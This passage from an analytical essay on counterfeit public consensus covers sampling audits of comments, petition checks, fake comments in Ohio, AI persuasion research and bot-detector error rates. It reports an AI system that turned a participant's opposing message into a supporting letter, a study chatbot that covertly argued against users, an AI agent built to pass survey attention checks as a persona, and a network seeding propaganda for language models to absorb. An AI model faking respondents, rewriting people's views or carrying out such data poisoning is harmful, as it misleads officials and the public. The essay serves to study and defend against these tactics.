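answers needed = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

Here *p* is the genuine share, *m* is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value that gives 95% confidence. The auditor doesn't know *p*, so they assume 0.5, which requires the most answers. For a margin of 5 percentage points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 384 answers. A small correction reduces this number when the sample is a large part of the crowd.

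| Claimed supporters | Answers for a 5-point margin | Answers for a 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 278 | 707 |
| 20,000 | 377 | 2,144 |
| 20 million | 385 | 2,401 |

The number of claimed supporters hardly affects how hard the claim is to check. If the share of fakes is the same, a randomly chosen supporter is just as likely to be fake among 20 million as among 20,000. A fabricator therefore doesn't make the audit harder by inventing another million people.

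An auditor who only wants to know whether there are any fakes needs fewer checks. If a share *f* of the supporters is fake, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of supporters are fake, checking 59 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. If 1% are fake, it takes 299 checks to have the same chance. So if 59 random supporters all confirm their messages, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than about 5% are fake. But a single denial among the 59 proves little, since the person may have forgotten, or a relative may have used the same email account.

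The comments on a docket may also come from several campaigns. Public Comment Search's *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, a lookup tool built by groups that supported the South Coast rules, traces most of the comments in its database to outside political firms, notably CiviClick and Swing Strategies. If one campaign is honest and another is not, a single sample of the whole docket could give an average that is misleading for both. An auditor who wants to judge each campaign needs about 380 answers from each.

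### Who gets asked, and who answers

The formulas work only if every supporter is equally likely to be asked. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and found that the supposed senders knew nothing about the emails, according to Canary Media. This case and that of the ten Bay Area residents who disowned their emails prove that somebody misused names, but they don't show how often. The lookup tool has the same limitation, because the people who use it and complain are mostly those whose names were misused. A campaign can also select its evidence by introducing reporters to its most convincing supporters.

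An auditor should finalize the list of supporters first and then draw names using numbers that neither side controls, such as the results of a later public lottery. Anyone could repeat the draw and confirm that the auditor didn't pick the most suspicious ones.

Non-response is harder to solve. At the South Coast response rate of about 3%, getting 377 answers would mean contacting roughly 13,000 of the 20,000 senders, and the resulting estimate could still be badly wrong. Suppose 12,000 of the senders are genuine and 8,000 are not. If 10% of the genuine senders reply but only 2% of the others do, because they take the email for spam, the audit gets 1,200 confirmations and 160 denials, and the crowd looks 88% genuine. If the rates are reversed because people whose names were misused are angry and reply more often, it looks 23% genuine. The true figure in both cases is 60%, and contacting more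 people would narrow the margin of error without correcting the bias.

It is better to ask fewer people and try harder to reach them. If 350 out of 400 people answer, the 50 who don't can move the result by at most 12.5 percentage points. An auditor can also start with email, which is cheap, then draw a second random sample from those who didn't reply and try to reach them by letter, phone and home visit.

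Some answers will also be false. If the auditor relies on the email addresses submitted with the comments, a fabricator who controls those addresses can confirm every fake comment. The auditor should find contact details elsewhere, such as in the electoral roll. If a commenter doesn't exist, the auditor should count the comment as fake rather than as a non-reply.

Forgetting causes the opposite error. Asking within days and showing people the message would reduce it, and the auditor could measure what remains by putting the same question to people who certainly did comment, such as those who also spoke at the hearing. If all the fake comments get denials, the correction is:

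fake share = (share denied − forgetting rate) / (1 − forgetting rate)

If 60% deny their comments and 20% of known senders forget theirs, the fake share is 0.4/0.8, or 50%.

### How California checks petitions

Election officials have long used samples to check petitions. In California, a proposed state law can go on the ballot if enough registered voters sign a petition for it. Under the state's Elections Code, each county that receives more than 500 signatures checks a random sample of 500 or 3% of them, whichever is greater. Officials compare each signature in the sample with the voter's registration record and estimate how many signatures are valid statewide. The petition fails if the estimate is below 95% of the number required and qualifies if it is above 110%. If the estimate falls in between, officials check every signature.

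A petition that needs 500,000 signatures fails if the estimate is 470,000, qualifies if it is 560,000, and gets a full check if it is 510,000. An agency could treat comments similarly by announcing, before drawing a sample, which results would settle the matter and which would require a larger sample, so that neither side could argue about the threshold after seeing the result.

Unlike the South Coast staff, petition officials check signatures against a file and don't have to wait for anyone to reply, so non-response isn't a problem. The agency has no such file for emailed comments, although a personhood credential would give it something to check.

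Samples are poor at finding people who signed a petition twice. A 3% sample has a 3% chance of including any given signature, but only about a 0.09% chance of including both signatures from the same person. Each repeat signer found in the sample therefore adds about 1,100 to the estimate for the full petition, so finding one more or one fewer by chance can change the estimate a great deal. Duplicates are easier to find among comments, because software can search the whole collection for repeated names.

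Neither kind of check shows what people thought they were supporting. A signature can match perfectly even if the voter misunderstood the petition.

### Which question to ask

Asking people "Did you send this?" exposes invented people and borrowed names, but it misses real people who sent an opinion that somebody else supplied. For example, in August 2026 Neighbors for Strong Communities texted Californians to ask them to write to the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, who was suing to block Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. According to The Intercept's *This Mysterious “Astroturf” Group Popped Up to Defend the Paramount Merger* (2026), the messages cited a reported threat by Paramount's chief executive to move the studio out of California. The group's website invited people to describe a time when they had lost a job or struggled to pay their bills, and software from the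 AI vendor Influent turned their answers into letters.

This tool turned an archival producer's message against the merger into a letter supporting it. If the producer had sent the draft without reading it, the honest answer to "Did you send this?" would have been yes.

Tanner Kelly, who founded Influent and co-founded the group, describes the letters as "AI-assisted" and says the software helps people tell their real stories. Kelly denied that the campaign was astroturfing and said it operated independently of Paramount, but would not name its funders. After the producer's article appeared, Kelly said the company had strengthened its safeguards to stop the system from inventing personal details. Kelly also pointed out that the producer had knowingly entered an advocacy campaign and given it a contrary answer to see what would happen.

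That objection is reasonable, because most people who follow a link to a campaign's website probably agree with the campaign. In The Contrarian, the producer asked the group to check earlier letters and tell participants to reread theirs. Asking a random sample of participants would show how many letters matched their senders' views. Bonta settled the case in September under pressure from the governor and other state leaders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California deal on Paramount-Warner Bros. merger spurs frustration, questions about political pressure* (2026). There is no evidence that the letters affected the outcome.

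An auditor could begin by asking people what they think of the proposal before showing them the letter, because some will agree with whatever they are shown. The auditor could then ask whether they sent or approved the letter, whether it says what they think, and whether any personal details in it are untrue. The results should stay separate. If 320 of 400 people sent their letters, but only 200 of those hold the view expressed, then 80% of the letters have real senders and 50% represent real support.

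California law now covers both problems in some cases. AB 1736, which the governor signed in July 2026, bars organisations that employ lobbyists from using people's names without permission in messages to state officials, and from creating a false impression of public support, according to the California Assembly Elections Committee (2026). Asking "Did you send this?" can expose the unauthorised use of names, but exposing a false impression of support may take the longer set of questions.

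Even a perfect interview can miss opinions that a campaign never passed on. Neighbors for Strong Communities had earlier asked residents of Knoxville, Tennessee, about a plan to remove surveillance cameras. A resident quoted in The Contrarian said the website wrote to the county commission for people who favoured the cameras, but offered no letter to those opposed or undecided. If so, every letter could have been sincere even if most respondents disagreed. An auditor should also ask the organiser how many people began the survey and what happened to the answers that did not become letters.

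### Asking the public directly

An audit of comments describes only the people who commented. Even if all 20,000 CiviClick messages were genuine, they would have come from about 0.1% of the district's residents. An official who wants to know what residents think can ask a random sample of them. A thousand answers give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and flooding the docket doesn't change the result. A poll can't fully replace comments, because many of the people it reaches have never thought about heat pumps, while a single well-informed comment may reveal a flaw in the rule.

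Polls can also attract fake respondents. Many online polls use opt-in panels, which anyone can join to answer surveys for small payments. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that takes such surveys. The agent answers as a persona with a set age, education and political outlook, remembers its earlier answers, and writes in a style that suits the persona. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, questions designed to catch careless or automated respondents.

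Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses, at about five cents each, would have changed which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 US election. So few would have been enough because the race was close. In a poll of 1,500 people, a lead of one percentage point is 15 people, so 16 extra answers for the other candidate would reverse it. The same 16 answers would barely change a 20-point lead.

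Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the danger and confuse several risks. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected this reply in May 2026. One author of the reply works for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online surveys, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes another study with ties to Prolific, which concluded that chatbots had not yet infiltrated survey data. Natalia Pinzón, an outside researcher, praised the study's rigour but warned that organised fraud by humans was a broader problem. The psychologist Leib Litman has found people trading survey accounts on Facebook, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

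Westwood showed what an agent can do, while the replies mostly concern what agents are doing now, so both sides could be right. For counterfeit consensus, the risk to a particular poll matters more than the average contamination across all surveys. Someone who wants to defeat a regulation has a much stronger motive to distort a poll about it than an ordinary survey cheat has to distort any survey. Attention checks may not stop them. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) found that different AI models do poorly on different parts of these checks, so a check that stops one model may let another through.

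Controlling who can enter the survey is a better defence. In address-based sampling, the pollster draws random addresses from a nearly complete list, such as a postal service's delivery list, and sends each a letter with a single-use code. Nobody can volunteer, so a fabricator has to control real addresses and hope that the pollster picks them. Suppose a region has six million addresses and a fabricator controls 1,000. If the pollster sends 5,000 invitations, the fabricator will receive fewer than one on average. Even if only 500 other households reply, the fabricator's expected share of the answers is about 0.2%. In an opt-in panel, the same fabricator could open 1,000 accounts and try to answer from all of them.

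A household can still ask a chatbot to fill in its survey, but it can submit only one response. Non-response is a more serious weakness, as it is in an audit of comments. People who feel strongly about gas heaters are more likely to reply, and pollsters can't correct for strength of feeling as easily as for age or income. Address-based surveys are also slower and more expensive than opt-in panels.

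### What AI interviewers would add

AI could make it much cheaper to follow up with people who don't reply. An AI interviewer could call in the evening, switch to Vietnamese or Spanish, and try again a week later. It could also ask people to explain their views in their own words and compare their answers with the letter, which a yes-or-no form can't do.

An honest AI would have to say that it is an AI and who it works for, and some people would then hang up. An unexpected call asking people whether they wrote to the government also sounds like a scam. The auditor could first send a letter with a reference number that people can check on the agency's website. People may also feel intimidated if an official body asks about their politics, so an independent organisation should hold the names and give the agency only the totals.

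The AI interviewer might also influence the answers through how it phrases a follow-up question or reacts to a hesitation. The auditor can test for this by randomly assigning half the sample to human interviewers who ask the same questions. With 190 people in each half, the comparison would reliably detect only differences well over 10 percentage points. To detect smaller ones, the auditor would need to run a larger trial before the audit.

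If a campaign supplies 20,000 phone numbers that it controls, it could also have voice agents answer every call, confirm the messages and describe convincing worries about the price of a heat pump. So an AI interviewer would still need contact details from a source the campaign doesn't control.

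## What changes once counterfeit consensus is exposed?

Exposure removes false evidence from the record, but it changes a decision only if it comes in time and somebody with authority acts on it. Ohio's energy regulators heard about fake comments against a solar farm two months before they ruled on it in March 2026, and they blocked the project anyway. Exposure may have less to correct among the wider public, because fake support doesn't always change many minds.

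### How much there is to undo

Fake supporters can influence people by making arguments or by making a view look popular. Exposing them makes their number worthless as evidence but doesn't weaken any good arguments they made. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them.

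AI systems are very good at arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes a study in which people discussed UK policies with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) reports that the AIs moved people's views about 5 points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. But Tadepalli finds no evidence of such persuasion outside studies.

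One reason may be that people outside a study seldom sit through an argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, or 21 percentage points.

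Each participant dealt with one chatbot, so the experiment did not test the effect of how many people seem to hold a view. Thomas Zerback and Florian Töpfl tested this with fake reader comments and found that a few could be enough to bias readers' impressions of public opinion, according to the University of Passau's *New article published*. In a related study, *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021) showed pro-Russian comments to 2,353 people and measured their own opinions and how certain they were. EU vs Disinfo, an EU project that tracks pro-Kremlin disinformation, summarises the research as showing that forged comments can change political opinions too.

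A reader who mistakenly concludes that most people oppose a policy can still support it. But the same mistake is enough to change the vote of an official who wants to follow public opinion.

*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger doses in simulation. Language models played 200 people, with opinions based on those of real Reddit users, and discussed a topic for 50 rounds. In some runs, the researchers added 80 AI agents that argued against the initial majority.

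| Topic | Position the AI agents pushed | Simulated people holding it without the agents | With 80 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| Brexit | In favour | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% |

He and colleagues think opinion moved least where the existing consensus was strongest, but their figures don't fit this well, since without the agents 89% favoured capitalism and only 80% favoured feminism. The effect of the number of agents is also unclear. On abortion, 5 or 20 agents made no detectable difference, but 40 did. Yet in a smaller simulation, a single agent whose posts reached all 50 simulated people raised the opposing share from 10% to 43%, so the number of people reached may matter more than the number of agents. The agents also argued for their position, so the simulations can't separate the effect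 of their arguments from the effect of their numbers. The simulated people were language models, which may be easier to sway than real people.

A real campaign produced much weaker results. Schroeder and colleagues note that during Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The researchers could have missed a small effect. Schroeder and colleagues add that the operation also aimed to spread uncertainty and distrust, so opinions and turnout are an incomplete measure of its success.

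A public comment docket is closer to Zerback's experiments than to Twitter, because the fabricator needs to reach only a few officials, and it is their job to look at the comments. A campaign that would go unnoticed among millions of posts can make up much of what a county board receives.

### Warnings, labels and corrections

Labelling a message as AI-written seems to do little to make it less persuasive. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Messages about public policies shifted their views by almost 10 points, whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author. Most participants believed the labels, but they had little reason to respond differently, since the arguments were the same either way.

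Readers also miss labels. In a German experiment with short texts on nutrition, only about 42% of people whose text carried a note crediting ChatGPT reported seeing any source, according to Hedrih, in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*. This limits what any label can achieve:

share of the effect that remains = 1 − (share who notice × share removed among those who notice)

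If 42% of readers notice a warning and it completely undoes the effect on them, 58% of the total effect remains. If it undoes half of the effect on them, 79% remains.

Warnings about a persuader's motives work better, at least in some settings. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive on UK policy questions. One version of the disclosure showed people the chatbot's instructions word for word. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that warning people before a conversation gave them some protection.

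*Just the Facts* (2026), however, found no detectable loss of persuasion when people knew that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory. Their belief still fell by 9.1 points on average. The loss could be as large as about 6 points compared with unwarned people, but at least half the effect very likely survived. An AI with good evidence may lose little persuasive power by admitting what it is trying to do.

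These experiments told people about the author or the aim of an argument. None showed people a crowd and then revealed, as a defender would, that it was fake. That should have a larger effect on anyone who was relying on the crowd's size, because it removes their evidence. But people may remember that a view seemed popular after they have forgotten that the crowd was fake.

Zerback and colleagues tested whether warning people in advance, known as inoculation, could protect them from fake comments. Of the three kinds of warning they tested, only the one that rebutted the same arguments the comments later made was effective, and its protection was short-lived. A defender can seldom know those arguments beforehand. It could use the first wave of a campaign to warn people who have not yet seen it, but it would have to repeat the warning, and a fabricator with a language model can quickly switch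 to new arguments.

A warning may still be better than silence. In an experiment with 534 people, Boman's *Protecting Against Disinformation* (2023) found that inoculation against an astroturf attack worked better than not responding, which is the common advice.

Corrections made after an event can work if they include evidence. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 Americans in total who held conspiracy beliefs about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 or the killing of Charlie Kirk in 2025. Within days or weeks of each event, some of them discussed their theory with a chatbot for at least five rounds. The researchers found that the chatbot could counter the theories while they were still forming.

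*Just the Facts* found that an AI that only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, reduced belief by 11.6 points, while one told to persuade without evidence was far less effective. If the same is true of fake support, a defender should show people the identical sentences and when they appeared, instead of only announcing that a campaign is fake.

### Fake comments in Ohio

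Open Road Renewables wanted to build a 94-megawatt solar farm in Morrow County, Ohio. The project, Crossroads Solar, needed a permit from the Ohio Power Siting Board, which must decide whether a project serves the public interest. According to Canary Media's *Are faked public comments about to tank an Ohio solar farm?* (2026), Doug Herling, a vice president at the company, read the public comments before the hearing in January. He found at least 34, all opposing the project, whose writers had apparently given false names or lied about living in the county.

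Canary Media looked up all 34 names in two online directories and found only one in the town the commenter had given. An email to that person bounced. Directories leave out some real residents, so letters or phone calls would have been a stronger test. The 34 were also hand-picked, so they can't show what share of all the comments was fake.

Herling then set aside the apparently false, anonymous and duplicate comments and counted the rest. More than 78% of the remaining commenters supported the project. Support was over 58% among those from Morrow County and 44% among those from the three townships where the company planned to build. Herling had a stake in the result, and some of the anonymous comments may have come from real neighbours who feared a quarrel. Still, the recount suggests that a modest majority of commenters from those townships opposed the project, so the opposition does not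 appear to have been invented.

The board denied the permit in March. Kowalski reports in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments* that the board acknowledged the concerns about fake comments but held that substantial opposition existed regardless. That may well be true, but Herling's figures are harder to reconcile with the board's reference to "strong, united opposition" in the area. In its order, quoted in PV Tech's *Rejected 94MW Ohio solar project 'raises serious questions' about process* (2026), the board noted that the parties "debate as to the 'unique' or verified character of some of these comments". The board could have settled much of that debate by contacting the commenters.

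However, the comments may not have decided the case. PV Tech's *'Anti-solar activists' may have undermined 94MW Ohio solar plant* reports that Craig Adair, another vice president at the company, said the decision was "based entirely" on the opposition of four local government bodies. The board's staff had recommended approval on 5 December, when Cardington Township was still neutral. Three days later, one of the township's trustees changed sides and it voted 2–1 against the project. The staff then reversed their recommendation and, under cross-examination, could give no specific reason except that vote.

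If Adair is right, removing every fake comment in January would have come too late, because the decisive vote had taken place five weeks earlier. Nobody has shown that fake comments influenced the trustee, who said only that the staff report "did not set well with him". But local officials had been hearing for months that residents opposed the project ten to one. An anti-solar group made that claim openly, and it was discredited under cross-examination. An inflated count can affect a decision indirectly when a local council believes it and passes a resolution, which the regulator then treats as independent evidence of what residents want.

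### What officials can do

Unlike the public, an agency can discount the fake comments, publish the count with and without them, contact the people named, postpone the decision, reopen it later or refer the case to prosecutors. *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (Kowalski, 2026) reported in August that Ohio regulators had done little about the problem. Catherine Turcer, director of the good-government group Common Cause Ohio, said that fabricated comments dilute the influence of people who take the time to write.

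The state had already faced a similar case. In 2023 the Cleveland Plain Dealer found that letters urging oil and gas exploration in state parks carried the names of dozens of Ohioans who had not given permission. In a letter published by the Ohio House, a lawmaker complained that the Oil and Gas Land Management Commission had known of the possible misuse for weeks without telling the public and had left the letters on the record. The lawmaker asked the Attorney General to investigate. Another Ohio House letter argued that officials should not "passively stand by" until more people discovered their own names on the letters, and recommended that the commission deny pending nominations of land for leasing.

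Canary Media's *'Falsified' public comments loom over Ohio state parks drilling decisions* reported that critics doubted the commission could fairly apply the legal criteria to the dozen or so leasing proposals already under review. Almost a year later, Becker, Grim and colleagues (2024), in *Ohio Oil and Gas Land Management Commission must remove deceptive letters*, were still calling on the commission to take the letters off its website.

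Deleting the letters would also destroy evidence, since a later investigator might need their wording and arrival times. An agency could instead keep each letter, add a visible notice that the named person had disowned it, and leave it out of any count.

The right response depends on how the agency used the comments. If officials considered only the arguments, exposing a fake comment that made a sound point gives them no reason to change their decision. If they relied on how much opposition there was, as Ohio's board did when it cited "consistent and substantial opposition", they need to know whether the total is right. An agency that says the numbers didn't matter should be able to justify its decision without mentioning them.

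### Why a late finding does less

A permit or a vote is much harder to undo than an opinion about a policy. Before a decision, an objector only has to persuade officials to ignore some comments. Afterwards, the objector usually has to show that the fake comments affected the decision, which is difficult when officials had several reasons for it. This is even harder in the Ohio case, because the board said that opposition was substantial regardless of the fakes.

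Appeals are also slow. *Will Ohio's largest solar project get OK?* (Kowalski, 2026) describes two other solar cases in the state, though fake comments were not the deciding issue in either. Opponents of one project appealed to the Ohio Supreme Court in October 2024, and the court did not rule until May 2026. The developer of Kingwood Solar, which the board rejected in 2022, was still waiting for a ruling when the project's agreement to connect to the grid expired. The board then asked the court to dismiss the appeal, citing the expiry. A company that proved fraud after a denial could therefore win its case too late to build its project.

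Late exposure can still deter future fabricators, but one who needs to mislead officials only until the vote may treat a later fine as a business expense. The net neutrality contractors paid their penalties years after the repeal they had worked for, and Southern California's check on suspicious comments became public eight months after the board's vote.

An agency can reduce this problem by checking comments before it relies on them. It could close the comment period, audit a sample, publish the results and allow two weeks for objections before voting. In Ohio, the township trustees would also have needed the audit results, because they voted before anybody had examined the docket.

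### Can AI-written notes arrive in time?

A correction on social media may stop being useful within hours. Community Notes, a system on X, lets users add context to a misleading post and shows a note publicly only if readers from across the political spectrum find it helpful. AI programs began writing some of these notes in late 2025. Forethought points out that AI-written notes go through the same human approval as other notes but may appear much faster, before a false claim has spread widely. It estimates that assessing a post and drafting a note costs roughly 1 to 10 cents, which is very little for a post with thousands of readers.

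Simulations by He and colleagues give some reason to act quickly. When they withdrew the 80 AI agents after 10 rounds, the opposing share ended only 1 point higher than it would have been without them. When they waited until round 30, it stayed 5.5 points higher, because the simulated people had begun to reinforce each other's new opinions. A note would probably achieve less than removing the fake accounts, though, because it leaves them in place.

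Drafting a note faster also does not shorten the wait for approval. Forethought suggests training a classifier to predict which notes a broad range of readers will find helpful. Some notes could then appear before the ratings arrive, with the actual ratings as a check. This would save time but risk publishing notes that readers later reject. Forethought presents the idea as a design proposal and gives no measurements of how much such notes reduce belief in a claim.

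Counterfeit consensus is harder to address with a note than a false statement is. A note can correct a wrong statistic by linking to the right one, but 500 posts opposing a bill might contain no false statements and still mislead readers about who is writing them. Showing this requires comparing accounts, which takes longer than checking one claim, and most raters could not repeat the comparison. People who agree with the posts may also refuse to rate the note as helpful, even if it is correct.

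Schroeder and colleagues propose a different tool, an optional "AI shield" that labels posts likely to come from a swarm, briefly explains their origin, and lets users hide them or move them down their feeds. They also want platforms to pool anonymised user feedback as an early warning, but acknowledge that a swarm could report its opponents as fake and approve its own propaganda. Notes that depend on ratings have a similar weakness if fabricators can become raters.

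### Does exposure spread distrust?

If counterfeit consensus is exposed often, people might come to doubt everyone. Schroeder and colleagues warn that some fabricators may welcome being caught, since a public that knows about fake accounts can become as confused as one that believes them. People can then dismiss real opponents as bots. The Ohio Environmental Council, which supported Crossroads Solar, told PV Tech that the reports of fake comments were themselves undermining confidence in the system.

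A warning can weaken honest messages as well as dishonest ones. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT. They all held a view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that the model was biased against their party, and one version of the warning included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other side. The warning made ChatGPT less persuasive, even though it was arguing for the view that most economists hold. A fabricator could use the same tactic against a defender by calling it partisan.

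Defenders can reply that a specific finding gives people less reason to doubt everyone else. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 comments on a docket are fake. If the agency announces only that "many comments are fake", an official might give every comment half as much weight. That penalises 8,000 real people and leaves the fakes with the same 20% share. If the agency instead identifies 1,800 of the fakes and wrongly removes 40 genuine comments, fakes make up only about 2% of what remains. The 40 people whose comments were removed need a way to appeal, but the other 7,960 genuine comments keep their full weight.

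The reply's arithmetic is sound, but people may not follow it. A reader who sees a list of 1,800 fakes might become more suspicious of the remaining comments, or might trust them more because somebody has checked. Zerback's results favour specific rebuttals for protecting opinions, not for their effect on trust. Researchers could test that effect by showing people the same docket with either a vague warning or a precise list, then asking how far they trust the remaining comments.

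Exposure also gives fabricators a reason to fake support for the side they oppose. Someone trying to discredit a campaign could submit clumsy comments in its favour and wait for a reporter to find them. The reporting on Crossroads Solar does not identify who wrote the 34 suspicious comments, so the comments are not evidence against the neighbours who opposed the project under their own names. An agency that finds fakes should remove them from the count without penalising the side they appear to support.

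## When should anyone believe an AI that says support is fake?

People should believe an AI that says support is fake if someone independent can check its evidence and if it has a low, measured error rate among people like those it accuses. High overall accuracy isn't enough, because when fakes are rare, a detector that seldom makes mistakes can still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags.

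### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 1% are fake. A detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine accounts. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes, but also 19,800 of the 990,000 genuine accounts. Only about 32% of its 29,300 flags are correct.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of fakes before any test:

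share of flags that are right = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Here *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of fakes the detector catches, and *f* is the share of genuine accounts it wrongly flags.

A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose the defender runs another test, with the same error rates, on the 29,300 flagged accounts. It flags 9,025 of the fakes again but only 396 of the genuine accounts, so about 96% of the accounts flagged twice are fake. If the second test instead wrongly flags 60% of the genuine accounts that the first test did, 11,880 genuine accounts are flagged twice, and only 43% of the accounts flagged twice are fake.

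| Base rate | Flags that are right after one test | After two independent tests | After two tests that share 60% of their mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 69% | 7% |
| 1% | 32% | 96% | 43% |
| 10% | 84% | 99.6% | 89% |
| 50% | 98% | Over 99.9% | 99% |

Two tests built on the same language model probably share many mistakes, so their agreement can itself be a false consensus. If the model finds a person's formal second-language English suspicious, asking it again with a different prompt is unlikely to help that person. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three AI agents that share a model family or document collection may provide much less independent information than a reader would expect from three separate messages.

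Even unrelated detectors can agree without being accurate. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analysed a five-day experiment on a small social network with 225 human accounts and 80 bots that had learned by trial and error to avoid detection. A language model and a conventional classifier agreed on about 95% of the accounts they assessed because both flagged almost everyone. Only about half of their flags were right.

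Reports from separate human participants were more informative. Bots made up about 26% of all accounts, 47% of those reported by one participant, 63% of those reported by two and 86% of those reported by four, though only seven accounts had four reports. The participants and the software agreed only slightly more often than chance, which suggests that they relied on different evidence. Combining them worked better than using either alone. However, La Gatta and colleagues first retrained the detectors on data from the experiment, and a defender facing a new campaign would not have such data.

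A defender should therefore choose a second test that can't fail for the same reasons as the first. If a coordination network flags a group of commenters, phoning a random sample of them is better than asking another model to read the same posts.

### Real people counted as bots

A false positive rate of 2% would be good by the standards of older tools. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017) measured 15% for an early version of Botometer, which also missed 11% of the bots. At those rates, if 1% of accounts were bots, only about one flag in 18 would be right.

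Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, ran Botometer on accounts known to belong to humans. In April 2018 it classified 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots. A year later the figure was 0.4%, perhaps because the developers had added those accounts to the training data. That same month, Botometer still misclassified 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of the staff of the German news agency dpa, so a low error rate on familiar accounts does not guarantee a low error rate on others.

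Gallwitz and Kreil then examined a published study that had counted almost 198,000 accounts posting about vaccines as bots. The study's researchers shared their list, and Gallwitz and Kreil inspected a systematic sample of 121 accounts. They found 116 people or organisations with no sign of automation and five harmless automated accounts. The supposed bots included a paediatrician in California, a public health officer from Kampala and a former director at the World Health Organization. If the sample was representative, the study had counted about 190,000 genuine accounts as bots.

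Another study had estimated that 9.9% of the Twitter followers of Germany's political parties were bots. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the study in 2019 with the same threshold, the estimate rose to 51.8%. They checked 109 of the supposed bots and found none that could properly be called a bot. More than a fifth had tweeted once and stopped.

Gallwitz and Kreil judged accounts by reading them, so a skilful fake could have fooled them too. They also went too far in doubting whether malicious social bots existed at all, since researchers documented the fox8 network a year later. Botometer, which had labelled real people as bots, also missed almost all of the fox8 bots.

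The number of flags is also weak evidence of the number of fakes. In the example above, the detector flagged 2.93% of the million accounts. If its false positive rate were actually 2.93% instead of 2%, a platform with no fakes would produce the same 29,300 flags. Gallwitz and Kreil add that researchers can produce almost any bot count they expect by moving the threshold.

### What a false accusation costs

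Gallwitz and Kreil cite a 2021 experiment by Wischnewski and colleagues, *Disagree? You Must be a Bot!*, as evidence that people treat opposing political views as a sign that an account is a bot. Amateurs seem to have labelled some of the accounts used to train Botometer, so the software may have learned the same prejudice.

Detectors can also mistake activists' behaviour for that of bots. The 2017 study found that the tool tended to give high bot scores to people who tweeted in several languages, and that it sometimes misclassified unusually active users and organisations. Members of a diaspora campaigning for change at home could easily fit all three descriptions.

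Suppose a tenants' association gathers 10,000 genuine comments and a detector wrongly flags 2% of them. A report of "200 fake comments" could damage the credibility of the other 9,800. To refute it, the association would have to find those 200 people and persuade them to identify themselves, though some may have hidden their views from a landlord they fear. If the council votes first, the correction will come too late to affect the decision. An opponent can exploit this by making accusations that take longer to disprove than to repeat.

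The standard of proof should depend on the harm an accusation could do:

minimum probability of being fake = *C* / (*C* + *B*)

*C* is the harm of excluding a genuine person and *B* is the benefit of excluding a fake. If *C* is nine times *B*, the defender needs to be at least 90% sure that someone is fake before excluding them. At a 1% base rate, one positive test from the example raises the probability to 32% and two independent positive tests raise it to 96%, so only the second result would justify exclusion. A much lower probability could justify a milder step, such as a polite phone call.

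### Can fabricated consensus fool the defender?

A defender that learns from the internet or searches it can absorb the fabrications it is supposed to detect. The best-known attempt to exploit this is the Pravda network, which republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. UTS (2025), a page from the University of Technology Sydney, counts about 182 domains covering 74 countries. Schroeder and colleagues note that the sites duplicate each other's articles, are awkward to use and attract few human visitors. This suggests that the sites are meant for the software that gathers text for language models. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls the practice "LLM grooming".

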